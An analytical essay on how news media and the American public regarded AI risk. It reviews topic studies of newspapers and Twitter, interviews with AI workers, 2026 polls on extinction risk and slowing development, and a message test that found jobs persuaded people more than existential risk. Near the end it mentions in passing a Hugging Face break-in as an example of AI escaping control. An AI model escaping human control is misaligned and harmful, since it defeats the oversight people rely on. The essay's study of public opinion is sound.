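Before he tested the distraction claim with Emma Hoes, Fabrizio Gilardi also measured the volume and tone of AI news with other colleagues. They proposed that the coverage contains four narratives: existential risk, effective accelerationism, immediate societal risks and balanced risks. The first three correspond to the views of extinction warners, accelerationists and present-harm critics. No narrative corresponds to the views of capability sceptics, so an article saying that AI is weak or will spread slowly would be hard to classify.

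The largest of these studies, *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), covers 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. The researchers used software to group words that appear in similar contexts and then labelled each group, rather than starting with a list of narratives. One Twitter group, labelled "Existential Risk", includes "take over", "destroy", "singularity" and "wipe out".

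These labels need some care. The newspaper group "X-risk Campaigns" includes the terms "doomsday", "autonomous weapons" and "campaign to stop", the last of which probably comes from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. That campaign wants a ban on weapons that choose their own targets, and its case doesn't depend on AI ending humanity.

Most of the groups have nothing to do with doom or hype. They cover subjects such as banking, surgery, smart speakers and robot vacuum cleaners. This is partly because the search terms included words as broad as "robot" and "big data", but it also shows how small a part of the news the quarrel over extinction was.

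The researchers charted 36 of the Twitter groups over time, choosing those they thought would be of general interest. Twitter closed the service they had used to collect posts, so the charts stop on 20 April 2023, about four weeks after the date on the pause letter. They can't show whether talk of extinction declined after 2023, and the paper has no such charts for the newspapers. The articles Ryazanov studied stop in May 2023. Running either method on the news up to the end of 2026 would show whether warnings about extinction gave way to stories about jobs and money, and how strongly those warnings came back.

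Anthis also conducted 30 interviews with people who work with AI in 2021 and 27 in 2023, with 13 people taking part in both years. He recruited them through LinkedIn events, so they were not a representative sample. They disagreed about whether to slow AI down or speed it up, among other things, but the paper does not report how many took each side.

Those who wanted more caution talked about racial bias, the environment and the power of large companies, concerns that have little to do with extinction. An Indian data scientist compared AI companies to the British manufacturers who bought cheap Indian cotton and sold the cloth back to India, ruining its textile industry.

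Those who wanted to go faster tended to think that ethics was settled or somebody else's job. Most had not weighed the risks and found them small. A software engineer from South America described his reaction to "catastrophic" and other big words: "I switch off completely." Hardly anyone who discussed the morality of AI gave weight to both its benefits and its dangers.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that this habit of simplifying can turn a warning into its opposite. When someone says that superintelligence is coming and that governments must therefore regulate it, investors may remember only that it is coming. Their example is Altman's remark in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai". They did not measure how often this happens, and Altman is one unusual reader. But Marcus makes a similar accusation against people who say AGI is near, and Altman's remark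 supports it better than any evidence Marcus offers.

### What people told pollsters

Americans used to be hopeful about AI. In 2018 Gallup found that 76% expected it to have a positive effect on their lives. In July 2019 Kelley and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, surveyed 10,005 people in Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, India, Nigeria, South Korea and the United States. The most common view was that AI could be good or bad for society, depending on what happened. The 2019 World Risk Poll found that 41% thought AI would mostly help their country over the next 20 years and 30% thought it would mostly do harm. People in Asia were more favourable than people in the West.

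Seven years later, only 11% of Americans said in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that AI was having a positive effect on society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Opinion has very probably worsened, but by less than the fall from 76% to 11% suggests, because Gallup asked what people expected for their own lives, whereas Ipsos asked about society now. Half of the Ipsos respondents did not call the effect either positive or negative.

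The poll was one of several that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers another, commissioned by *Politico*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports CBS's own poll, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers one by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. All four polls were of American adults.

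| Dates in 2026 | Poll | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–15 September | Public First for *Politico*, 2,064 people | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| 13–15 September | The same | Whether AI is "good enough" and should pause, or should continue because of its benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| 16–18 September | YouGov for CBS News, 2,051 people | Whether to slow or stop development | Slow it, but not stop it |
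| Four days to 20 September | Ipsos for Reuters, 1,277 people | Whether slowing down would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Published 8 October | AP-NORC | The speed of development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The first row adds up to 63% who saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The share was 60% among people who had voted for Donald Trump, who calls the fear a hoax, and 70% among those who had voted for Kamala Harris. About half of all respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. The poll can't settle which view is right, because members of the public generally have no direct knowledge of what AI leaders believe.

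These results do not show that the events of September changed anyone's mind. For that, a pollster has to ask the same question before and after. Ipsos did ask twice about AI's effect on society, and the share who thought it was negative rose from 36% in August to 39%. If the August sample was about as large as the later one, a change of less than four points could easily be chance.

Older polls with different questions suggest that many people already had this fear. In April 2023, days after the pause letter was published, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. Trippenbach and colleagues, the campaigners who tested messages about AI in 2025, report that concern about losing control of AI had held steady at around 60% in various polls. The 63% who saw a risk in September 2026 may be a real increase from the 46% who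 were concerned in 2023, but a person can think a risk is moderate without being concerned about it.

CBS News found that most Americans worried that AI models would harm people on their own, but even more worried about people misusing them. In May, four months before Coxon resigned, CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reported that a majority expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, as a majority had for the past year. Two-thirds already doubted, before the September warnings, that government policy would ensure that people used AI appropriately.

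Polls outside the United States have found less concern about AI, at least about its use at work. A European Union survey in 2025 found that more than 60% of Europeans viewed robots and AI in the workplace positively, although 84% wanted them managed carefully. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that European workers generally have stronger legal protection than American ones, so the same technology may threaten them less.

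### Believing and caring

Political scientists define "salience" as how important people think an issue is compared with others. Salience is different from agreement, so someone may tell a pollster that AI poses a significant risk of destroying humanity, then vote based on food prices and never mention AI to anyone.

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where two of the four campaigners work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity, but people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. When few voters care strongly about an issue, lobbyists and officials have more influence over it, so AI regulation may not become law even though poll after poll shows majority support.

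Google searches show the same pattern. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the one-sentence statement appeared, and the Bletchley summit that November had little effect on them. They rose again in August 2025, as a small part of a much larger surge in searches about AI and suicide after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI. Searches for "AI regulation" had been close to zero until then. The comparison with Raine's case is striking, although Google publishes only relative figures and a frightened person may be more likely to type "will AI kill us" than "AI extinction".

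In the AP-NORC poll of October 2026, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also thought it highly important to limit harm to the environment and to help the economy grow, while about half said so of innovation and slightly fewer of competing with China. These results don't show how high the public ranks the danger of AI among its concerns, because respondents rated only aims for AI policy and could call every one important. They did not have to say whether AI mattered more than crime or the cost of housing.

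People can believe in a danger without being very concerned about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned *The Terminator* when he talked to pollsters about AI, but his main worry was that driverless trucks would take his job. He also told them, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." A person may reasonably spend little time on a danger, however large, if he thinks he can't affect it.

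### What would make people act

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and his colleagues showed 1,063 Americans short messages about AI and asked which would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. A message that people picked equally often as most and least compelling scores zero. Unlike the rating scales that Hoes and Gilardi used, this method makes people choose between messages.

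Jobs came first and children second. Weapons did modestly well. People more often picked the other three themes as least persuasive, and existential risk came last. According to the abstract, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

The order of the themes is probably right, since the gap appeared among such different people. But three messages are few to judge a theme by. Mental health scored badly mainly because of one line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that line, the theme's average was zero. One clumsy sentence about extinction could have lowered that theme's score similarly.

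The test also only ranks the six messages and doesn't measure how many people each one moves. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but seldom connected the threat to politics. They thought it was up to them to retrain. A campaign about jobs could therefore win every comparison without leading its audience to take political action.

The campaigners give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction do poorly with the public. People who are reminded of death tend to defend their existing beliefs and dismiss the reminder. They underestimate exponential growth, so the pace of events in "AI 2027" feels unrealistic to them. They also find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives, whereas a parent can easily imagine losing a child.

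All three effects are well known from other subjects, but the campaigners admit that they have no direct experiments on AI. They also discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that frightened a large audience and influenced policy. They answer that in 1983 many people remembered bombed cities, and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. That is plausible, but it means extinction can work as the subject of a campaign, though the campaign may need something real to remind people of.

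They accept that AI could cause extinction and want strict rules to prevent it. They hope that voters worried about jobs and children will demand safety tests, outside audits and legal liability, and that these will also guard against catastrophe. They concede that the plan could fail if politicians introduce only parental controls for chatbots. Their finding that their preferred warning works worst is more credible because it is not what they would most like to hear. But it also supports the strategy that the Seismic Foundation already favoured, and one of the four works for a campaign consultancy.

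### Did autumn 2026 prove them wrong?

The message about extinction came last in the test, but eleven months later a warning about extinction became the biggest AI story of the year. According to The Straits Times, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown, so the warning apparently reached a large audience.

Following the news takes much less commitment than signing a statement or voting. The Future of Life Institute's statement against superintelligence had 134,015 signatures in August 2026. If 63% of American adults see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, well over 150 million people hold that view. Even if every signatory were American, fewer than one in a thousand of those people would have signed. The comparison is rough, because most of them have probably never heard of the statement and the count predates Coxon's resignation.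 But it gives an idea of how many more people can share a concern than act on it.

The strongest evidence against the campaigners is the AP-NORC result. Jobs easily beat existential risk in the campaigners' test, but a year later AP-NORC found that the public considered human control of AI and the protection of workers about equally important. However, people can want human control for reasons other than existential risk, such as chatbots that give bad advice or weapons that pick the wrong target. AP-NORC also did not make anyone choose between human control and protecting workers.

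If there was a change, the campaigners' own theory could explain it. They argue that people judge a danger by how easily they can think of an example. News stories had already given people examples of harm to children, and the break-in at Hugging Face gave them an example of AI escaping control.

Trippenbach and his colleagues could check this by showing a similar sample the same 18 messages and a nineteenth about the Hugging Face break-in. If the old messages about extinction still came last and the new one did well, people would be responding to the break-in more than to the idea of extinction. A monthly poll in which people name the country's most important problem, without choosing from a list, would test whether the concern lasts. Membership of campaign groups, donations and letters to legislators would show whether anyone acted on it.
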